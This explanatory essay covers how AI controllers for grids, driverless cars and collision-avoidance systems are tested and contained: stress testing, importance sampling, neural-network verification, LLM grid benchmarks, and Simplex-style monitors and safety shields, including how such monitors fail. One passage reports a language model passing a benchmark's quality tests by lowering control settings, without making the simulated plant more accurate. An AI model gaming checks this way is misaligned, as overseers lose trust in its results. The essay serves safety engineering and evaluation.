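A robotaxi company can learn from thousands of similar cars making similar trips, but a grid usually has one main control room, and large blackouts may be decades apart. Suppose a grid has a large blackout every 20 years on average. By the rule of three, an operator that gave control to AI would need 60 years without a large blackout to show that the new rate was no higher than the old one. Showing a 20% improvement by Kalra and Paddock's standard would take about 2,500 years. Ten similar grids could pool their records and finish in 250 years, but all of them would have changed greatly by then.

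The blackouts also differ too much to treat as repeated trials of the same thing. A controller that could have managed Ohio's overloaded lines in 2003 might not have prevented the excessive voltage in Spain in 2025.

Grid operators could count smaller events instead, as Waymo counts injuries because deaths are too rare. Lines trip and voltages leave their normal range often enough to analyze statistically. But fewer small failures don't necessarily mean fewer large ones. In the Iberian blackout, devices that protected individual plants helped bring down the whole grid.

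## How are rare failures looked for before deployment?

Grid operators can't wait 60 years to learn whether a controller is safe, so engineers search for rare failures, mostly in simulation, where they can test thousands of emergencies in an afternoon. They also put a system into operation in stages to limit the damage from any failure they missed. For small neural networks, they can sometimes prove that a particular failure can't happen.

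### From old data to a live grid

A hypothetical grid operator wants a learned model to decide when to connect shunt reactors, the coils that lower the voltage. Spanish operators connected theirs by hand in April 2025 and ran out of time. Before the model controls every reactor on the grid, it goes through seven stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that should stop the project |
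|---|---|---|---|
| Historical data | Bad decisions in situations the grid has already met | How the voltage would respond to the model's own choices | The model misses a voltage problem that operators caught |
| Simulation | Harm from the model's own actions, including in emergencies that never happened | Errors in the simulator | The model makes a stable grid unstable |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Late commands, lost messages, wrong units | How the rest of the real grid behaves | A command misses its deadline |
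| Shadow mode | Trouble with missing readings and unusual switching arrangements | The effects of acting on the output | A decision would have broken a voltage limit |
| Advisory use | Whether operators understand and question the advice | What happens when nobody checks it | Operators follow a planted error in a training exercise |
| Limited closed-loop use | Feedback between the model and the grid | Faults that need many units or rare weather | A reactor switches on and off repeatedly |
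| Wider release | Interactions between many units | Events rarer than the record is long | Several units fail for the same reason |

Tests on historical data are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. Five years of readings taken once a minute come to 2.6 million records, yet they might include only a dozen serious voltage problems. Assigning records to training and testing at random also inflates the score, because a model that trains on the reading from 10:01 and is tested on the one from 10:02 can do well by memorization alone. Testing on a later year avoids this. However the data are split, though, the records show how the voltage responded to the operators' choices, not to the model's.

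Using a simulator that calculates how the grid responds, the team can replay the morning of the Iberian blackout with the AI model controlling the shunt reactors, then repeat it with one reactor out of service or a voltage reading stuck at its last value.

*Hardware-in-the-loop testing* connects the real controller to a simulated grid that runs in real time. It finds faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a command that arrives half a second late because the communications network is busy. Manufacturers reproduced the false frequency reading from the Blue Cut fire by feeding a recorded voltage into actual inverters. A simulated inverter that always measured frequency correctly would have stayed connected, so the test would have missed the fault.

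In *shadow mode*, the model runs on live data, and engineers record its outputs without acting on them. They compare the outputs with what the operators did and investigate each disagreement, some of which will turn out to be the operator's mistake. The comparison becomes less reliable as an event goes on. If the model would have connected a reactor at 10:00 and the operator didn't, the grid at 10:05 is in a different state than it would have been had the model's output been followed.

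When a model gives advice, the test also covers the people who receive it. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists what control room staff need before they accept a new tool, including accuracy, a clear message, round-the-clock availability and a way to take manual control if it malfunctions. A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret, because operators who follow 99% of the recommendations may have found that the model is good or may have stopped checking. Planting a wrong recommendation in a training exercise is one way to test whether they still check.

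Next, the model might control one reactor at one substation, only in the daytime and with at most one switching operation every ten minutes. This is the first stage in which the model reacts to voltage changes caused by its own actions. Wider release adds interactions between units. For example, models at two neighbouring substations might both connect their reactors in response to the same high voltage, together push the voltage too low, and then both disconnect them again. Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut was a problem of this kind.

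Before each stage begins, the team should write down which result would end it, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually explain away one bad run. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version of this rule, in which a system gets more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and someone responsible for escalating the problem. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the rule on a working system. If the team retrains the model after a failed stage, testing starts again with the historical data, because the earlier results describe a different model.

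Even a long trial on the live grid will include few emergencies. If a system makes 600 decisions and none is dangerous, its true rate of dangerous decisions could still be as high as one in 200, by the rule of three (95% confidence). Whether the team finds rarer failures depends on which situations it chooses to simulate.

### Choosing scenarios and arguing that they are enough

Developers of driverless cars have put the most work into choosing which scenarios to test. A scenario starts as a sentence, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a wet road". Engineers give each quantity a range, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 15 metres per second, then pick exact values to run. Any car passes at 50 metres and a low closing speed, while no driver could avoid the crash at 5 metres and 15 metres per second, which leaves a third of a second to react. The runs between these extremes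 are informative because a good system can avoid crashes that a poor one can't.

A developer who claims to have tested the whole operational design domain has to show that the tests cover a list of conditions, and that the list includes the conditions found on the road. The first task is mostly counting combinations. Eight conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, with five values each make 390,625 combinations, which is a lot even for a simulator if each one needs many runs. Engineers often settle for covering every *pair* of values, such as heavy rain with low sun, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen tests. Many faults need only one or two conditions to occur, but the 2023 UK flight-planning failure needed six attributes in one flight plan, and tests that covered every pair could easily have missed it.

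The second part of the argument is harder because nobody can count conditions that are missing from the list. Recorded driving gives a rough estimate. According to a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}$$

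If a developer has logged 200,000 encounters with other road users and 40 types have come up exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would meet a new type about 20 times a day.

The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. For example, a Nissan threw a woman in front of a Cruise robotaxi. If engineers had classified the event as "pedestrian in the road", which every developer tests, the formula would have counted it as a familiar type.

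### Making rare events common

Scenario tests show whether a system can handle a situation. To estimate how often it will fail, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. The simplest method is to draw conditions at random according to their real frequencies, run the simulation many times and count the failures. For rare failures this takes too long. The typical error in a count is about its square root, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run a second.

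*Importance sampling* gets the same accuracy from fewer runs. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, and engineers then count each failure as less than one to correct for this. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where *F* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is the real probability of that run's conditions and *Q* is their probability in the simulator.

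Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes violently on an icy patch. Each condition occurs independently in one run in 1,000, so both occur in one in a million. The simulator raises each to one in 10, and the crash now happens in one run in 100. After 10,000 runs, which take less than three hours, there are about 100 crashes. Each one counts as

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.001}{0.1 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

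of a crash. The total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 runs, or one in a million, the same answer for a ten-thousandth of the work.

In real cases, the weights usually differ from one failure to another, which makes the estimate less accurate for the same number of runs. Failures that the engineers didn't think of are a more serious problem. Suppose the same car also crashes once in a million runs because of glare from a low sun, and the simulator leaves glare at its natural frequency. There is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 runs include such a crash. The engineers would most likely report half the true crash rate, with no sign in their results that it was wrong.

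The estimate also depends on accurate real-world frequencies. If violent braking and ice each occur in one run in 500, rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the true failure rate is four times the estimate.

### Stress testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

If engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can have a program search for them. One of the best-documented searches concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the system that tells airliner pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Both systems give this advice about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The developers of ACAS X had a computer work out the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations, rather than writing it rule by rule, so the system's mistakes are hard to predict by reading its logic.

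Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for encounters in which prototypes of ACAS X would let aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. They put the actual ACAS X software into a simulator. A search program controlled the random part of the simulation, which was how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. In simplified form, it gave each encounter a score of

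$$\sum_t \log P(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide} \\ -d & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

where *P* is the probability of the pilots' behaviour *x* at each time step *t*, *R* is a fixed reward and *d* is the distance at the closest point. The distance term guides the search towards close passes before it has found a single near-collision. The probability term makes it prefer plausible behaviour, since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Without that term, the search would mostly find that a pilot who swerves hard enough at the last second can hit another aircraft whatever ACAS X does.

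For each starting position, the program tried up to 2,000 variations, favoring those that began in ways that had already led to close passes. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The search was clearly faster, but the speed-up can't be calculated because random simulation never succeeded.

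In one of the two-aircraft cases, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb while the other aircraft was below. The pilot took five seconds to react, and by then the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the pilot climbed from below towards the other aircraft. In another case, three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate and kept converging at the same height. The software coordinated climbs and descents between pairs of aircraft, which doesn't always work for three. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

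The 18% figure is the share of already dangerous starting positions from which the program could reach a near-collision, often through behaviour that real pilots avoid, so it doesn't estimate how often ACAS X fails. To compare failure rates, the ACAS X team used large sets of random encounters. In a set of 75 million, near-collisions fell 17%, from 436 per million with TCAS to 363 with ACAS X. In a smaller set, they fell 54%. The measured benefit therefore depends a good deal on which encounters the test's designers include.

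Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them handled. From 2,700 starting positions, the program found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. This kind of comparison is useful after any software update because it could show what the new version has made worse, even if that version is safer overall, as might have happened with NATS's rewrite in 2021.

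The simulator was simpler than real airspace, with noise-free sensors and pilots who obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. When a search found no failure, the team couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the program had missed something. The results still became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

Researchers have since applied the method to driverless cars, with the search program controlling pedestrians instead of pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats ACAS X as one application of a general method in which a tester defines the failure, decides which parts of the environment the search may control and sets the reward. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works internally, which suits neural networks.

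### Accelerated tests for driverless cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a search of this kind with importance sampling, so that their tests both find crashes and estimate the crash rate. The car under test drives among simulated vehicles that mostly behave like ordinary traffic. Occasionally one makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in, and a neural network controls when and how. Each crash then counts as less than one in the estimate, and the more the network raised the probability of the move, the less the crash counts.

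Training that network was the hard part because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic, so a network that learns from every second of driving gets hardly any useful signal. The researchers removed the uneventful stretches and joined the remaining moments together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what they kept.

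The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. Dividing Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by these factors would give between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The researchers also tried the method with a real car on two test tracks, one laid out as a motorway and the other as city streets. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so the tests give little evidence of whether the car's cameras would have recognised a real vehicle.

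The speed-up applies to estimating the crash rate in a particular model of traffic. If drivers in that model never reverse out of a side street, the dangerous ones won't either, and a car that can't cope with this will still get a good result. Real driving includes such events whether or not anyone thought of them, so 2,750 accelerated miles are weaker evidence than 275 million miles on the road.

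A network trained to exploit one car's weaknesses may test another car poorly, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the surrounding traffic to suit the car under test. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk field, which scores how dangerous the situation is at each moment, so that the learning program gets useful feedback even when there is no crash.

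### Removing one line at a time

Grid operators have searched systematically for dangerous situations for decades. They run the grid so that it can lose any single line, transformer or generator and stay within its limits. Engineers call this the *N-1* rule, because a grid of *N* components must work with one missing. Control room software simulates each loss under current conditions and warns operators about any that would overload other equipment. The same check works for an AI's actions. Before the hypothetical reactor model connects a reactor, a program can simulate the grid with that reactor connected and each line out of service, one at a time, and reject the action if any outage would pull the voltage too low.

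Testing every pair of outages takes much longer than testing each outage alone. A grid with 46 lines has 46 possible single outages, 1,035 double ones and 15,180 triple ones. A grid with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs. Engineers therefore use quick approximations to pick out the pairs that look dangerous and simulate only those in full.

The rule suits failures that happen one at a time and for unrelated reasons. It doesn't cover the Blue Cut case, where one short circuit made many solar inverters disconnect together. In Ohio in 2003, three major lines tripped within about 36 minutes, so operators who knew about the first loss would have had some time to prepare for the next.

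### Contests for grid controllers

Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of contests that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Contestants write a program that keeps a simulated grid running as demand and generation change. At each step it can disconnect or reconnect a line, change how lines join inside a substation, or adjust generators. If the grid collapses, that scenario ends. More than 300 people took part in the 2020 contest held with the NeurIPS conference, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. One track stress-tested the programs with an automated opponent that took lines out of service.

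*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of that year, found that programs using machine learning kept the grid running over long periods, which earlier expert systems and optimisation methods had not managed. This was partly because optimisation methods ran short of computing time. The result is decent evidence that a learned controller can find useful switching actions that people and older software miss.

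The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contest is weak evidence about blackouts. *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), by Artelys, a software company that entered a later round, describes the grid as synthetic, with five-minute steps. The last half-minute of the Iberian collapse would fit inside one step. Grid companies have been cautious about using the results. At the 2023 session in Delft, staff from the operators Elia and TenneT gave talks on the problems of moving from the contest to a real grid, according to TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023). The tool Artelys is developing for TenneT is advisory and works out switching plans a day ahead.

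### Benchmarks for language models

Language models need different tests because they answer questions and operate other software instead of controlling switches directly. In December 2025, EPRI published a benchmark with more than 2,100 questions from 94 experts on 35 power-sector topics. The best models scored 83–86% on multiple choice, according to the American Public Power Association. Without answer options, scores on the same questions fell by an average of 27 percentage points, and the top models scored only 46–71% on expert-level questions. Letting the models search the web raised scores by 2–4%.

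The second format is closer to control-room work, where operators aren't given four options that include the correct answer. The tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so today's scores may be higher. EPRI Journal advises utilities to begin with uses where errors are easy to spot and do little harm. This kind of benchmark can rule a model out for harder work, but a good score doesn't show that the model will request the right information or detect an incorrect reading.

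PowerAgentBench, published in two parts in June 2026, tests whether language models can carry out an engineer's task with simulation software. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard grid model with 46 lines. Language models had to find the 20 most dangerous of its 1,035 possible pairs of line outages, but could check only 80 pairs. Simple programs without a language model did the same task for comparison. The table counts a dangerous pair only if the model or program both checked and reported it.

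| Model or program | Average number found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Program that picks the most heavily loaded lines | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 |
| Program that mixes three screening methods | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 1.6 |
| Command-R | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.3 |

The program that picks heavily loaded lines also found the single worst outage every time, while GPT-5.5 found it in only some of the eight versions of the grid. Command-R checked more dangerous pairs than its score suggests, but it usually failed to submit a report. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for adjusting the generators. The calculations covered overloaded lines but not voltage, so a top score would not show whether a model could find a collapse like the Iberian one.

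*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how a grid behaves in the seconds after a short circuit. Each model had to pick the three most dangerous of ten faults, simulate them, recognise that one would make the grid unstable and compare possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small version of Qwen failed every time. Haiku and Qwen mostly failed at operating the simulation software, not at judging the faults.

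These scores are much better than those in the search for double outages, but the task was easier because there were ten candidates instead of 1,035 and the instructions set out seven steps. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A rate that high may be acceptable for an assistant whose work an engineer reviews, but not for a system that acts alone.

In *PowerBench* (September 2026), the models tested did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many of the failures came after a model had retrieved the information it needed, so better search tools wouldn't fix those failures.

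### Proving that a network stays within limits

The methods described so far run the system on chosen inputs, so they can miss failures on inputs that weren't tested. *Formal verification* covers all inputs in a given range at once and either proves that the output stays within a limit or finds an input that pushes the output past it.

A network with one input and two units shows how this works. Its output is

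$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Suppose *x* is a voltage between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value, and the output must never exceed 0.7.

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Over this range, 2*x* − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *x* − 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The method calculates that the output is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Since 0.8 is above the limit, the method can't prove that the network is safe.

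But the network is safe. With both units positive, the output is (2*x* − 1) − (*x* − 0.5) = *x* − 0.5, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gave a wider range because it combined the first unit's highest value, at *x* = 1.1, with the second unit's lowest value, at *x* = 0.9, although no single voltage produces both.

One remedy is to split the range. For *x* from 0.9 to 1.0, the same method gives an output between 0.3 and 0.6, and from 1.0 to 1.1 it gives 0.4 to 0.7. The output doesn't exceed 0.7 in either half, so the proof is complete. Another remedy, which the best modern tools combine with splitting, is to track how each unit depends on *x*. Here, that gives the exact answer immediately.

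Larger networks are hard to verify because a unit can often be either positive or zero within the input range, and the tool may have to consider both cases. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most of them in large groups, but nobody can be sure in advance that a given proof will finish.

### Aircraft and power-flow networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its table of advice took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. In 2017 a Stanford team led by Guy Katz proved several properties of these networks, including that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took many hours. The team's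 software also found inputs that violated other properties and that random tests might never have found.

Each proof covers a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. It covers only the network, so it doesn't show that the aircraft will turn in time or that the sensors measure the other aircraft's position correctly.

ACAS Xu is now a standard problem in a yearly contest for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks that the tools had to work on, and the table lists some of them.

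| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is sensible in stated situations |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predictions roughly obey grid limits |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

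The power-flow networks predict the cheapest safe settings for a grid's generators faster than conventional software can calculate them. For each network, the tools check whether supply matches demand at every point, and whether line flows, generator outputs and voltages stay close to their limits. They check only small changes around a level of demand known to have a safe solution, so a proof for demand near that of one winter evening does not cover a summer afternoon.

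In 2020, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark and Caltech covered wider ranges of demand. They calculated the worst violation a power-flow neural network could produce on grid models with up to 300 connection points. It was up to ten times larger than the worst they found by testing samples, and it occurred at the edges of the range of demand in the training data. Training the network on a wider range than it would face in use reduced the violations. Because demand is unusually high or low at the edges of the range, this is a strong reason for grids to prefer proofs over sampling where feasible.

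The 138 million parameters of VGG-16 make the verification tools look more capable than they are, because verifying a small network over a wide range of inputs can be harder than verifying a huge one when only a single pixel changes. The vision transformers in the contest are so small that they label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and their designers simplified them to make proofs possible. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of a correct answer to an operator's question.

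Verification tools can also be wrong. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems designed to catch false proofs. When tools give conflicting results, the one reporting a violation has to produce an input that causes it. A company that relies on a proof for safety would do well to get it from two independent tools.

### Wrong simulators and missing rules

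A search, however fast, can only find failures that the simulator can produce. Before the Blue Cut fire, an engineer could have simulated millions of line faults in California and seen every solar plant stay connected, because nobody had modelled how real inverters misread a jumping voltage. Simulator errors also produce false alarms. Some of the simulated near-collisions with ACAS X began with a sudden climb towards another aircraft. Real pilots would be less likely to make that climb because they get an early traffic warning, which the simulator left out.

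Engineers check a simulator by replaying recorded disturbances and comparing its output with the measurements. Good agreement on ordinary days is little help, because the search is for extreme days, and few recordings of those exist. A model's test results can also improve without the model becoming more accurate. In another part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, language models had to repair a simulated solar plant that failed all eight quality tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all ten attempts by lowering four control settings. The repaired model describes a real plant only if that plant has the same settings.

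Formal verification of a network needs no simulator if the property being checked concerns only the network's output, but someone has to state that property. Someone also has to define failure before a program can search for it. Dai and colleagues note that in December 2025 a US regulator disclosed that Waymo was recalling software that could let its cars drive past stopped school buses. A program that searched only for collisions could have run through millions of such encounters without reporting a failure, because the car hits no one in nearly all of them.

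An otherwise well-designed test can have the same gap. If a simulation of the Cruise crash had ended at impact, it would have counted one collision with a pedestrian but missed the car pulling away with her underneath. To catch that, engineers would have had to keep the simulation running and specify that a car must stay where it is after hitting a person.

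## Can simpler safeguards or a human operator contain an AI's mistakes?

No test can rule out a failure that nobody thought to look for, so engineers also prepare for an AI system to go wrong in service. They can add a simple device that overrides dangerous commands or ask a person to supervise. Both methods are older than AI, and engineers have decades of evidence on how each one fails.

### A simple controller on standby

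In *runtime assurance*, a simple trusted monitor overrides a complex controller before the system crosses a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, according to Crenshaw (2008). Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified but that performs less well, and a monitor switches between them.

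The monitor has to act well before the system reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 mph and two feet away from it. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore distinguish *admissible* states, which break no limit now, from *recoverable* states, in which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits from then on. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, in which engineers work out how far the state could move before the next check and make the monitor switch that much earlier.

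Engineers can calculate all the recoverable states in advance, but this is practical only for fairly simple systems. Alternatively, the monitor can check whether the current state is recoverable by repeatedly simulating the simple controller's response from it, and switch to that controller just before the response would stop working. Hobbs and colleagues note that this second method becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

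### How much room a train needs

Suppose learned software drives a train at 40 metres per second (144 km/h). The simple controller can only apply the brakes, which slow the train by 0.7 metres per second every second, and they take 2 seconds to act. The train needs

$$40 \times 2 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 0.7} = 80 + 1{,}143 = 1{,}223\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, so the monitor must act at least 1,223 metres before an obstacle. If it checks only once a second and the AI might be accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared between checks, it needs another 70 metres.

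This calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The table shows what happens if one input is wrong and the monitor acts at the calculated distance.

| Error | Extra distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes take 3 seconds to act, not 2 | 40 m | 27 km/h |
| Speed sensor reads 38 m/s, not 40 | 115 m | 46 km/h |
| Wet rails reduce braking to 0.6 m/s² | 190 m | 54 km/h |
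| Wet rails reduce braking to 0.5 m/s² | 457 m | 77 km/h |

A 5% error in the speed reading is enough to cause a serious collision, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and a braking train loses much of its speed in the last stretch before it stops.

Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but the train would then often brake in situations that the AI could have handled. A monitor that allows for both the 5% speed error and the worst rails in the table would act 1,857 metres before the obstacle, which is 634 metres too early on a dry day with an accurate sensor. Even the shorter distance of 1,223 metres is further than a driver or a camera can usually see, which is why main-line railways rely on signals rather than sight to keep trains apart.

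### Older safeguards

Railways have used monitors like this for decades. Automatic train protection calculates a braking curve from the train's speed, position and braking strength and the track's gradient, and applies the brakes if the train goes faster than the curve allows. It works the same way whether the driver is a person or a neural network. An interlocking prevents a signaller from setting two conflicting routes. But these devices, like the protection relays on power lines, only block an action or disconnect something. The simple controller in a Simplex design has a harder job, because it may have to keep the machine running.

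The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already in wide service on American F-16 fighters, repeatedly simulates an emergency pull-up and compares the path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system.

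Auto GCAS supervises a pilot rather than an AI, but in both cases people may switch off a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

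### A safety shield on a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a "safety shield" that checked an AI controller's actions on the simulator used for the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. The controller was trained by *reinforcement learning*, meaning it tried actions and adjusted itself to earn more reward, in this case for keeping a small grid running. At each step it could disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated the next step. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocked the action and the controller did nothing.

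The hardest test began with a line out of service. Each controller had 20 runs of up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours of grid time. A third version split the controller into two levels, one that proposed changes to the network and one that carried them out.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line load, as a share of the limit | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
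| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

On average, the shield roughly tripled survival, but it didn't keep the lines within their limits, although Malik describes those limits as hard constraints that the shield guarantees. The shield could block a harmful action but couldn't fix an existing overload, and doing nothing on an overloaded grid may be dangerous.

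The two-level controller did best, but its shield acted only about once in four runs, so most of its advantage over the shielded one-level controller probably came from the controller. Malik didn't report this test for a two-level controller without a shield, so the shield's effect can't be separated from the controller's. On a larger grid, the plain controller without a shield and the two-level controller with one both survived all 200 steps, with peak loads of 88% and 87%. That test was evidently too easy to show whether the shield was useful.

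The test was also unrealistically easy for the shield, which predicted the next step with the same model that the simulator used to determine what happened. A real grid can differ from its model, and its measurements can arrive late or not at all. The shield predicted only one step ahead, so it could miss an overload that builds up gradually. It also didn't check voltage, so it would not have protected against a collapse like the Iberian one. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and its text still contains a note about inserting the charts. It illustrates the method but is very weak evidence that a shield would protect a real grid.

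### Does the AI then need less testing?

Runtime assurance has a big advantage for software that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that developers needn't verify the monitor again each time they change the controller. A fleet that updates its software every six weeks could keep the same monitor.

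Testing the AI and the monitor separately could save a lot of time. Suppose an AI issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated to the AI's mistakes, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. Confirming that rate by testing the combined system would take 3 million hours without a failure, by the rule of three. Testing the parts separately would take 300 hours for the AI and 30,000 simulated emergencies for the monitor, which a developer could manage.

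The AI's quality still matters. If retraining made it issue a dangerous command every hour, one would get through every 10,000 hours, even with the same monitor. The same would happen with the original AI if fog caused most of its mistakes and also made the monitor miss one in 100 of them. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They also advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra equipment can fail too.

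*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe rule for when the monitor switches to the backup depends on how well engineers know the states from which the backup can recover. The train's state is little more than a speed and a distance, but a grid's includes thousands of voltages and power flows, so engineers have to use cautious approximations that make the monitor intervene more often than necessary.

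A monitor with bad data can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The developers of Auto GCAS added checks for missing signals and implausible readings so that a failed navigation sensor couldn't make it roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was also a fairly simple override, but it had no such protection when the single sensor it relied on failed. A monitor also needs its own sensors, which protection systems usually have.

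Switching can also do harm. If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the danger has passed, the AI may make the same mistake again, and control can pass back and forth many times a minute. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out equipment. On a grid, the voltage would also jump each time a shunt reactor connected or disconnected. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names sudden transitions as a main problem of Simplex and proposes blending the two controllers' commands. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. That stops the chatter but gives up whatever benefit the AI provided. A compromise is to keep the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such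 as an engineer's approval.

### When stopping isn't safe

An aircraft in flight and a grid that has to keep supplying power have no safe state to switch to, so the backup has to keep them in a condition it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern for an aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Neither is completely safe (the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, for example), but both give people time to find a better solution.

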